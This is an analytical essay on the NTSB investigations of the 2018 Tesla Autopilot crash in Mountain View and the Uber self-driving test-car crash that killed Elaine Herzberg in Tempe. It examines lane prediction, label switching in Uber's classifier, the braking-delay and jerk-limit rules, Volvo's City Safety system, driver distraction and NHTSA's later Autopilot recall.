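Two days after the service centre installed the new version, Tesla released another. This update changed the vision system in ways that Tesla said would help the system recognise "poor and faded lane markings" and predict lanes better. Between 14 March and the crash, Tesla tried 13 times to send the update to the Model X wirelessly, but every attempt failed because the connection was poor.

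The NTSB wrote that it was unknown whether Tesla's later changes would have prevented the crash, so it does not follow that a bad signal caused the driver's death. Determining how the new software would have handled that gore area would require either knowing why the old software failed or testing the new version there.

In June 2018 Tesla released another update, which immediately warned drivers whose hands were off the wheel if the car detected an unusual lane line, or if it found no valid lane and had no vehicle to follow. Whether this would have helped depends on which of the engineers' two guesses is right. If the software had lost the lane, the warning could have come once the sedan dropped out of view, nearly 4 seconds before the impact. If it had mistaken the gore for an ordinary lane, the warning might not have sounded. The update also let the car brake for unknown objects in its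 path based on camera data, without waiting for the radar. Tesla described it as a way to alert drivers and soften impacts, and did not expect it to prevent every crash at highway speed.

The Tempe investigation got further, even though it too involved a learned component that nobody explained. Uber's log preserved the label that the classifier gave the pedestrian at each moment, so the NTSB could trace each label through Uber's written rules to the brakes. The data the NTSB published from the Mountain View log include speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead, but not the lane lines that the software predicted, so they don't show how the software got from the camera image to the steering angle. An engineer could use the Tempe report to choose a rule to change and predict the effect, but would learn from the Mountain View report only that the lane prediction needs to be better.

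### The phone, the warnings and the crushed cushion

The NTSB's other findings about Mountain View are better supported. Diagnostic records on the driver's work phone showed that a strategy game was the frontmost application when he crashed. In the 11.5 minutes before the impact, the phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, about what an online game needs. He had also had the game open between 9 and 10 on each of the four previous mornings, on his way to work. His wife said he never played while driving, and the records can't show whether he was holding the phone at the time of the crash. The Board concluded that the game had "most likely" distracted him.

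He was playing a game as he approached the place where Autopilot had nearly driven him into the divider four days earlier. He knew about the problem and had told a friend, whereas earlier accounts of overreliance tend to assume that drivers don't know what their car gets wrong. He also watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. Perhaps his two successful corrections had reassured him, but the evidence doesn't show what he thought.

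Autopilot's check on the driver's attention did not prevent the crash. The car had warned him three times on this trip to put his hands on the wheel, but not in the last 15 minutes, though he let go several times for more than 10 seconds. The software would have allowed him three minutes with his hands off the wheel. Even a much stricter limit might not have saved him, because his hands had been off the wheel for only about 6 seconds when the car crashed.

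The attenuator, the cushion in front of the barrier, was already useless when the Tesla hit it. On 12 March a Toyota Prius had crushed it at more than 75 mph, and that driver had survived. The California Highway Patrol attended but did not tell Caltrans, the state transport department, which discovered the damage eight days later. Caltrans put out cones and a barricade while it looked for a replacement, and repaired the attenuator on 26 March, three days after the Tesla crash. Drivers had hit it at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did, and another hit it that May, so faults in Tesla's vision software do not explain all the crashes at this gore.

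The NTSB concluded that with a working attenuator the Tesla driver "most likely would have survived". It could not make this kind of statement about the software. For the attenuator, it had evidence from tests in which engineers crashed light trucks and cars into the same model at about 60 mph and measured the forces, and from the Prius crash, which happened at a higher speed in the same spot.

The NTSB began its probable cause with Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", followed by the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to overreliance and probable distraction by the game. The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver was a contributing factor, and the ruined attenuator had made his injuries worse. The Board named Autopilot first even though it could say very little about what had gone wrong inside the software. Oddly, it had left Uber's software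 out of the Tempe probable cause after describing that software's part in detail.

### The NTSB's case against NHTSA

The Board also criticised NHTSA in the Mountain View report. NHTSA had declined to write rules for Level 2 systems and planned to act if it saw a trend of defects. The NTSB called this approach "misguided, because it essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur".

The NTSB also criticized the Autopilot investigation that NHTSA had closed in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA had described how the car checked for hands on the wheel without evaluating whether the check kept drivers engaged. It had examined what Tesla's engineers did to guard against misuse, but not how much misuse was occurring. It had also noted that Autopilot would run on any type of road, but had not assessed the effects of drivers continuing to use it on unsuitable ones. The NTSB thought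 Tesla's logs could show how common misuse was. When it asked Tesla for any studies of drivers' habits, the company's lawyers replied that it had no such analysis.

NHTSA had some reason to be cautious. Its power to order a recall depends on finding a defect, and the Department of Transportation argued at the time that early rules could stifle innovation. But NHTSA's own enforcement guidance said that a system might be an unreasonable risk if it failed to allow for distracted drivers, and that the purpose of assessing risk was to prevent injuries. By that standard, the agency's 2017 investigation had left out the most important part. The Board asked NHTSA to look at Autopilot again, and to add crossing vehicles and roadside equipment to its tests of automatic braking. All five Board members signed a statement by one of them, Jennifer Homendy, that described NHTSA's approach as "hands-off".

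### The second Autopilot inquiry and the recall

NHTSA opened a new defect investigation on 13 August 2021, a year and a half after the Mountain View report. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes in which Teslas ran into scenes where emergency crews were working, injuring 17 people and killing one. The investigation covered an estimated 765,000 cars. The earliest was the Culver City crash, as the law firm Babst Calland noted in *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*.

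NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, in which it examined crashes, tested cars and studied how drivers behaved. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 after discussions with the agency. The recall covered every model Tesla had built with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million cars. Tesla conceded in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

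The recall's remedy was a software update. Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, reported that the update added alerts and checks, including some for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The NTSB had been asking since 2017 for Autopilot to be confined to those highways, but the update did not do this. The recall addressed drivers' failure to notice lane-prediction errors like the one at Mountain View, but not the errors themselves.

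By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had come to agree with much of what the NTSB had argued. It wrote that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities", and that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

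On the day it published those conclusions, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that had already received the update. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one test, the agency's investigators covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes alone don't show whether the recall worked, because two million cars will have some crashes whatever software they run. A fair judgement would need the crash rates before and after the update.

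NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether the update made drivers more attentive, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on that question.

NHTSA has continued to investigate Tesla crashes one at a time. In early 2020 the NTSB counted 14 special investigations by NHTSA into crashes with Autopilot on. By July 2026 the total over a decade for all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems had reached 46, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), and NHTSA had upgraded a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. That same month NHTSA closed an inquiry into complaints that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly, the opposite of the fault in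 Culver City. It had been examining 695,000 cars since 2022 and ended the inquiry because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

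## Tempe 2018: how Uber's software tracked the pedestrian without predicting her path

On a dry Sunday night in Tempe, Arizona, five days before the Mountain View crash, Elaine Herzberg, 49, began crossing the northbound side of Mill Avenue, pushing a bicycle on her left. The wide median behind her had decorative brickwork that looked like a path and signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. An Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, was approaching her in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route.

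Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her and kept detecting her until the impact. It gave her three different labels, none of them "pedestrian", and for the first four seconds it did not predict that she would be in the car's way.

Investigators could establish this because Uber gave them a summary of what the software had detected, labelled and planned. When the NTSB asked, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data from the moments before the crash, and the investigators built their timeline from it.

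### How the software predicted a path

The car used radar, lidar and cameras. The radars had the longest range, up to 180 metres straight ahead, compared with a little over 100 metres for the lidar. The cameras' range depended on the light and the size of the object. The software combined the readings from all three, giving some tracking methods priority over others and newer observations priority over older ones. It reported no sensor or system failures on that trip.

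The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from the goal that went with its label. Three other rules in Uber's design mattered in Tempe:

- If the label changed, the software stopped using the history from before the change.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as standing still and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
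- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. But the software could still predict that the person would cross, using their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept detecting them and kept labelling them a pedestrian.

Each of these rules has a plausible reason behind it, though the NTSB does not give Uber's reasons for most of them, so the ones here are guesses. A change of label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object, such as a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van, and the van's old positions would then be misleading. Many of the objects a car detects but can't identify, such as bins and bushes, are standing still. A car that expected everyone at the roadside to step into the road would make little progress.

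Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its operator training used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they encountered real jaywalkers during testing. By March 2018 the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why a new label erased her movement

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when software discards an object's history. A man is walking across a road towards an approaching car's lane. Twice a second, a sensor measures his distance from the edge of that lane, and the first four readings are 6.0, 5.3, 4.6 and 3.9 metres.

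As with the plastic bag, the software can calculate his speed from two readings. He has come 0.7 metres closer to the lane in half a second, so he is moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, he will walk the remaining 5.3 metres in about 3.8 seconds. So after only half a second, the software can predict that he will step into the lane and roughly when.

Now suppose his label changes at every reading. The software then treats 5.3 metres as the first position of a new object, so it has no earlier position to compare it with. The same happens at 4.6 and 3.9 metres. The sensor has measured his position correctly four times, but the software never calculates that he is approaching.

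The software still has to predict where the pedestrian will go. If it treats the pedestrian as static, it predicts a position that stays 3.9 metres from the car's lane. If it labels the pedestrian a vehicle following its current lane, it predicts movement up the road, still 3.9 metres from the car's lane. The two predicted positions are soon far apart along the road, but neither prediction includes sideways movement, which alone determines whether the pedestrian enters the car's lane. In both cases the planner finds a clear lane and drives on.

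Keeping the same label for two readings in a row may not help much if the readings are close together in time. The man walks 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The apparent edge of a person with a bicycle could easily shift by that much between lidar scans because the laser has hit a different part of them.

### From 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

The timeline in the NTSB's final report shows the software's labels for the pedestrian switching back and forth. The preliminary report had given a simpler order of unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, which sounds like steady progress towards the right answer. In the timeline, the lidar supplied every label after the first, and "left lane" means the through lane next to the car's own.

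| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | New object with no history, and "other" has no goal |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Label kept, so history and a lane-following goal |
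| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Static after each change, along the left lane when the label stayed the same | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label kept, so history and a lane-following goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | New label, no history, no goal |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | New label and no history, but given a goal |

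Radar probably detected Herzberg first because it has a longer range. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) away at that point, and just under 100 metres away when the lidar detected her. The radar had also estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. The radar's estimate might not have helped, since radar is best at measuring how fast something is approaching, and she was walking across the car's path.

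From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "other" and nothing reset the pedestrian's tracking history. She walked several feet towards the car's lane during that second, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was, because that was its rule for unknown objects. A steady label would therefore not have been enough unless it was also one that allowed the object to move.

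At 3.9 seconds the software had a label that allowed movement and about 0.3 seconds of history. Herzberg had just walked into the left lane, and the software predicted that she would travel along it, as a vehicle would. That goal seems to have outweighed the short history. *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022), a set of slides by an NTSB staff member, lists among the system's problems that it relied more on an object's label than on the object's earlier positions to work out its direction.

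The label then changed several times in just over a second. Each change to or from "vehicle" erased the tracking history, and the system went back to predicting that she would stay still. When it relabeled her a "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, it again treated her as static, then predicted a tenth of a second later that she would travel along the left lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software now had to plan a path around her. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, into the gap the plan relied on. The plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds, the software labelled her a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. The software then registered an emergency, which triggered a one-second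 delay in braking.

Even then, the software had not predicted that she would cross. It registered her as being in the car's lane because she was already there. By this time the car had slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

One step in the timeline doesn't quite fit the rules. When the software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it had no tracking history under that label and predicted that she would stay still. It again had no history when it reclassified her as a bicycle at 1.2 seconds, but it assigned her a goal immediately. The NTSB noted that path prediction depended on more factors than its table could list, and one of these presumably explains the difference. The published description of Uber's rules is good but not detailed enough for an engineer to rebuild the software.

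### What the discarded positions would have shown

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough check of how much the lost history would have helped. Mill Avenue was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Subtracting the bicycle lane and the two 13.6-foot through lanes shows that the left through lane started about 20 feet from the median and the car's lane about 33 feet from it.

Herzberg was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and just entering the left lane at 3.9 seconds. She had therefore walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk pace of nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace, she would need another 2.3 seconds to cross the left lane and would reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the car's record, she was partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

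By 3.9 seconds before the crash, a straight line through two of the pedestrian's positions was enough to predict it. The car was then 243 feet away and could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, which a passenger would notice but is much gentler than an emergency stop. The positions are approximate, and real tracking software has to allow for errors in every measurement, but the sensors had supplied most of what the software needed to predict the crash.

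The NTSB gave three reasons why the software mispredicted Herzberg's path: it could not identify her as a pedestrian, it ignored an object's history once the object's label changed, and it had no jaywalking goal to assign to pedestrians. Adding only that goal would not have changed what the car did, because the software could assign it only to objects labelled "pedestrian", and Herzberg never had that label. With a correct and steady label, the software might have predicted her crossing even without the goal, because its design allowed it to use a pedestrian's observed movement.

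### Crosswalks and the word "because"

Press reports gave jaywalking as the main explanation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only if the object was near a crosswalk. RTÉ's *Uber self-driving car software did not recognise jaywalkers* cited the NTSB as saying that the car had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian because she was jaywalking. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, wrote that Uber had not programmed the car "to recognize and react to jaywalkers".

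The reporters' mistake is understandable. They were writing before the NTSB had adopted its final report, and one sentence in the agency's factual report on the software seems to mean that the classifier checked for a crosswalk. In it, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

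But a few pages earlier, the same document describes how the software predicted the movement of pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk and whose label stayed the same. That rule would be pointless if the software couldn't label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians. The NTSB confirmed this in the analysis section of its final report, writing that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, so it had no expectation about where such people would go.

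Unfortunately, the NTSB also kept the sentence with "because", slightly reworded, in the factual pages of the final report. The agency's own Poland repeated the misreading nearly three years after the Board had adopted an analysis that contradicts it, listing among the system's problems the lack of a pedestrian classification for someone crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

The distinction matters because the two readings put the fault in different kinds of component, although the software failed to label her a pedestrian on either reading. If the classifier had contained a condition about crosswalks, that designed logic would fully explain the wrong labels, and an engineer could find the condition, delete it and expect the right label to appear. On the correct reading, no written rule kept the software from labeling her a pedestrian, so the reason it didn't has to lie somewhere in how it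 classified what the sensors detected.

A crosswalk condition also would not explain why the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" while she walked at a fairly steady pace across an empty stretch of road. It could explain only why the software never classified her as a "pedestrian".

A weaker version of the press account could be true. If most of the pedestrians in Uber's training examples were on pavements and crosswalks, the classifier might have been less likely to label someone in the middle of a road as a pedestrian. That tendency would have come from training, though, and the NTSB published no evidence for or against it.

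### Why the labels changed

Transport Topics (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, opened the Board's meeting on the crash by saying that the system had "waffled" between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". His description fits the timeline, but neither the factual report nor the final report explains why the classification changed. The NTSB came closest to a reason when it wrote that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system).

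As Ranney explained, Uber built its perception software mostly from learned models, so there may be no rule to find. There are several possible explanations, and the published evidence bears on some of them.

Distance could explain the early changes in the label. A laser scanner gets fewer reflections from a person 100 metres away than from one nearby, and a classifier with only a few points may well be unstable. But the label also changed when Herzberg was less than 100 feet from the car, going from "bicycle" to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds.

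Darkness may also explain some of the changes. On the video from the car's forward cameras, she comes into view only about two seconds before the impact, her shoes first and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. Before that, the software may have relied mostly on the lidar. Darkness doesn't explain the last two changes either, because they happened after she had become visible.

The classifier may have mislabeled the pedestrian because she was pushing a bicycle. A person doing this looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and Uber's training examples may have included few such people. That would help explain the label "bicycle", but it explains less well why the software repeatedly labeled her a "vehicle" during the first three seconds.

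These explanations could all be partly right. Choosing between them would require the scores behind each label, but the published timeline contains only the labels. Classifiers of this kind normally score every possible label and report the one with the highest score. If "vehicle" and "other" had almost equal scores, tiny differences between scans could have switched the result. Large swings in the scores would suggest that something in the data was changing.

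An experiment would have better shown whether the bicycle confused the software. Uber had the recording of the crash and the software that had been running. Its engineers could have removed the bicycle's laser reflections from the recording and run it through the same classifier to see whether the label settled on "pedestrian". They could also have driven the same kind of car past someone pushing a bicycle across a closed road, by day and by night. The NTSB did not report that anyone had tried either test.

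The Board did not pursue the question because it reasoned that every system under development will misidentify things, so a company that tests one on public roads has to expect this and have other protections in place. It faulted Uber for failing to manage that risk. This reasoning is sound for preventing another death, because good safeguards work whatever the classifier gets wrong. But it leaves an engineer who wants to improve the classifier with only a list of its mistakes.

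The rest of the explanation is much stronger because, given the labels, a reader can follow Uber's rules from one line of the timeline to the next and see why the software made each prediction, except at 1.2 seconds.

### The fix and the replay

Uber changed how its software predicted paths before returning to public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and predicted the object's path from both its whole history and the possible goals for its label. It could also treat crossing a road away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal.

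The NTSB asked Uber what difference its changes would have made in Tempe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version detected Herzberg and labelled her a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software then predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

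Replays like this are among the best evidence about software because the new version receives the same data as the old one, so investigators can compare the results moment by moment. The recording is a faithful test up to the point where the car would have braked. After that, a slower car would have been further back than the one that made the recording, so the claim that it would have stopped in time depends on simulation. That is a fairly safe inference, because the car would have had more than 4 seconds to stop.

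The way Uber set up the test gives better grounds for caution. Uber ran it, and the NTSB described the results as what Uber had reported, without mentioning any check of its own. The engineers had also had six months to work on the software, and this was surely the scene everyone at the company most wanted the new version to pass. Passing it doesn't show how the software would have handled other people with bicycles on other dark roads.

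The September version also contained changes beyond those Uber had described to the NTSB. The factual report mentions "other changes" without listing them, and Uber had planned some of its technical changes before the crash. At least one of the unlisted changes must have affected how the software classified objects. Keeping the tracking history helps the software predict where an object will go but, by Uber's description, does not affect how the object is classified. Yet the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 4.5 seconds before impact onwards, while the old version had detected her more than a second earlier than that and never classified her correctly.

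So Uber had apparently improved the classifier, or the way the software combined data from its sensors. As with the car door in Pittsburgh, Uber could show that the new software worked on the old recording without having to say what had been wrong with the earlier version.

The replay therefore doesn't show which change would have saved her. Even the old rules might have predicted the crossing if the label had been correct and steady. The rough calculation from her positions suggests that a complete history might also have been enough, even with the changing labels, unless the rule for "other" objects or the lane-following goal had still prevented the prediction. The NTSB wrote only that some of the changes, which included new braking rules and the use of Volvo's own safety system, "could have directly affected the outcome". Uber could have separated the effects of the labels and the history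 by running the crash data through the March software, altered only to keep the history when the label changed.

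## Tempe 2018: the safeguards that did not stop the car

Uber's software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when Elaine Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 43 mph. The car had good brakes and a Volvo system that could apply them for pedestrians, and the woman in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over in an emergency. The car still hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and it had slowed by those 4 mph mainly because it was approaching its next turn.

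The software detected the danger late partly because its classification of the pedestrian kept changing, and nobody has explained those changes. The last 1.2 seconds are easier to explain because Uber's engineers had written the rules for emergency braking. Anyone can change one rule at a time on paper and estimate how fast the car would have been going at impact.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. According to the NTSB's factual report on the software, the limits were 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) of braking and 5 metres per second cubed of jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. At that jerk limit, a car that starts with its brakes off takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². A stop at 7 m/s² would throw passengers hard against their seat belts, but Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake harder,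 averaging about 9 m/s² on that road.

If the car could avoid a collision within both limits, the software simply braked. If it could not, a rule called action suppression withheld any planned braking for one second. The software used the second to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path, and the operator could use it to take control. No sound or light told her that the second had begun. What the car did next depended on the situation:

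- If the hazard had gone away or proved false, the car drove on.
- If the car could now avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
- If it still could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. That fear was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking, but they show the risk of stopping when the driver behind does not expect it. The delay was in effect a rule that Uber's engineers had written to protect the car from mistakes by its perception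 software, most of which was learned. The NTSB accepted that such a delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development.

However, when a real obstacle stayed where it was, the rule always led to an alert and a gentle slowdown rather than hard braking. An emergency was defined as a situation that already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and the braking needed to avoid an obstacle in the car's path increases as the car approaches it. The car could therefore brake hard after the delay only if something had changed in the meantime, for instance if a vehicle ahead had sped up.

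### What the early reports got wrong

The NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was "not enabled while the vehicle is under computer control", to avoid erratic behaviour. The report also said that Volvo's own collision avoidance system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018) merged the two statements into a simpler account, reporting that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking to prevent erratic behaviour.

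Uber had turned off Volvo's system, but for other reasons. Uber's own software could still brake at up to 7 m/s², and would have done so if it had recognised the danger in time. The preliminary report was also wrong that Uber's system had no way of alerting the operator, since it sounded an alert after the one-second delay. In 2019, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly placed the alert at the start of the delay, when it could have helped slightly more.

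The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. By then the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 40.5 mph, and no brakes could have stopped it in time. The software planned a gradual slowdown, but the data do not show whether it began, because of a short communication delay. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched the software off. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

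Uber had three separate braking rules to reconsider: the delay, the ban on braking hard unless it would prevent the crash, and the limit on jerk. Saying the brakes were "switched off" that night is close to the truth about what they did, but it wrongly suggests that the repair was to switch them back on.

### What harder braking would have done

The figures below use basic physics to estimate the effect of each rule. They are idealised calculations, not NTSB findings, and assume that the car travels in a straight line, the brakes respond perfectly and the pedestrian stays at the point of impact.

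Gentle braking of about 2.7 m/s², starting 3.9 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car and was well within Uber's limits. Even at 2.2 seconds, the car could just have stopped within those limits, including the jerk limit, which required braking to build up slowly. But the software was then still predicting that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. It identified the emergency one second later, when braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash.

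At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Judging by the speeds in its log, it had about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at roughly 8.5 m/s², above the 7 m/s² limit, so the software treated the crash as unavoidable.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² at once, it would have reached the point of impact at about 8 m/s (18 mph), with about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph. Braking reduces the square of the speed by twice the deceleration times the distance, so the square of the speed at impact would have been 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22), or about 64.

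But the jerk limit ruled out braking at 7 m/s² immediately. If the braking starts from zero and builds up at 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22 metres in about 1.22 seconds, before its deceleration reaches 7 m/s². By then it has slowed by only 3.7 metres per second, to about 35 mph.

| From 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: emergency braking withheld, mild slowing for the turn | 39 mph (recorded) |
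| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit in March 2018 | About 35 mph |
| Braking builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s², Uber's later limit | About 24 mph |
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s² | About 18 mph |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s², the average the police calculated | Stops about 1 metre short |

The speed in the second row is slightly too high, because the car was already braking a little for its turn. Including that braking lowers it to about 32 mph. The last row is too optimistic, because real brakes take a fraction of a second to take effect, and that delay would have used up the spare metre. In all the calculated cases, the car would also have arrived later, by up to half a second where it did not stop, while Herzberg was walking out of its lane at nearly 6 feet per second.

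On these figures, the jerk limit made a larger difference than the one-second delay, which most accounts of the crash concentrate on. Removing the delay and allowing the car to brake for a crash it could not prevent would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 to 7 mph if the jerk limit had stayed in place. Few people outside the investigation noticed the limit, which probably worked well in ordinary driving, where braking gradually makes for a smooth ride.

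Uber changed all three rules after the crash. It shortened the delay in steps, testing as it went, and then removed it. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its results there are weak evidence of how often the new rules would cause needless hard braking at 45 mph on a busy road.

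### Volvo's own safety system

The Volvo XC90 came with City Safety, a system that combines forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking and can respond to pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's City Safety system. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. These problems were real, but the companies solved them within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. Federal rules did not prohibit switching City Safety off, because they did not require cars to have such a system.

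Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with slightly different speeds and angles based on the video. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before, without any action by the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way.

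Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which covers the step at which Uber's software failed. The simulation shows how the brakes would have responded once City Safety had detected Herzberg and classified her correctly, but not whether it would have done so at night for a woman pushing a bicycle. The car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on, just above the 43 mph that the NTSB gives as the system's upper limit for handling pedestrians.

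A physical test gives Volvo stronger support. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European programme Euro NCAP had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and it avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

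If so, a standard feature of new Volvo XC90s would have protected Herzberg better than the experimental software that replaced it. The NTSB wrote that Uber's system was in some respects less able to avoid collisions than Volvo's. Uber could have accepted that for a while if another safeguard had compensated for it, and it was relying on the operator to do so.

### The operator

Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. It allowed them to drive for up to ten hours a day, with a break after four and a half.

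The operator in Tempe, a 44-year-old woman, had worked for Uber since June 2017. A camera inside the car recorded her on the night of the crash. Before leaving the garage, she took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. She then looked down towards that spot for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34 per cent) that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, during her first lap, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

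She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that Uber's operators used to report problems. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The log doesn't show where she was looking, but the tablet was mounted above the place where she had put the phone. Records that the police obtained from streaming companies are more damaging to her statement. They show that her streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

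The operator last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Almost all of the system's label changes happened while her eyes were off the road.

Whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash depends partly on how visible Herzberg was. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the scene much brighter than it looks in the car's video, although the preliminary report had mentioned that street lights did not directly illuminate the part of the road she was crossing. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the same Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB also allowed for the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was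 just entering the left through lane, and nothing blocked the view between them.

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. It seems to have subtracted the time the car needs to stop from the time left before the impact. This underestimates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one that keeps its speed. By the same idealised method as before, the driver had about 2.6 seconds. Either figure supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

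### Complacency or choice

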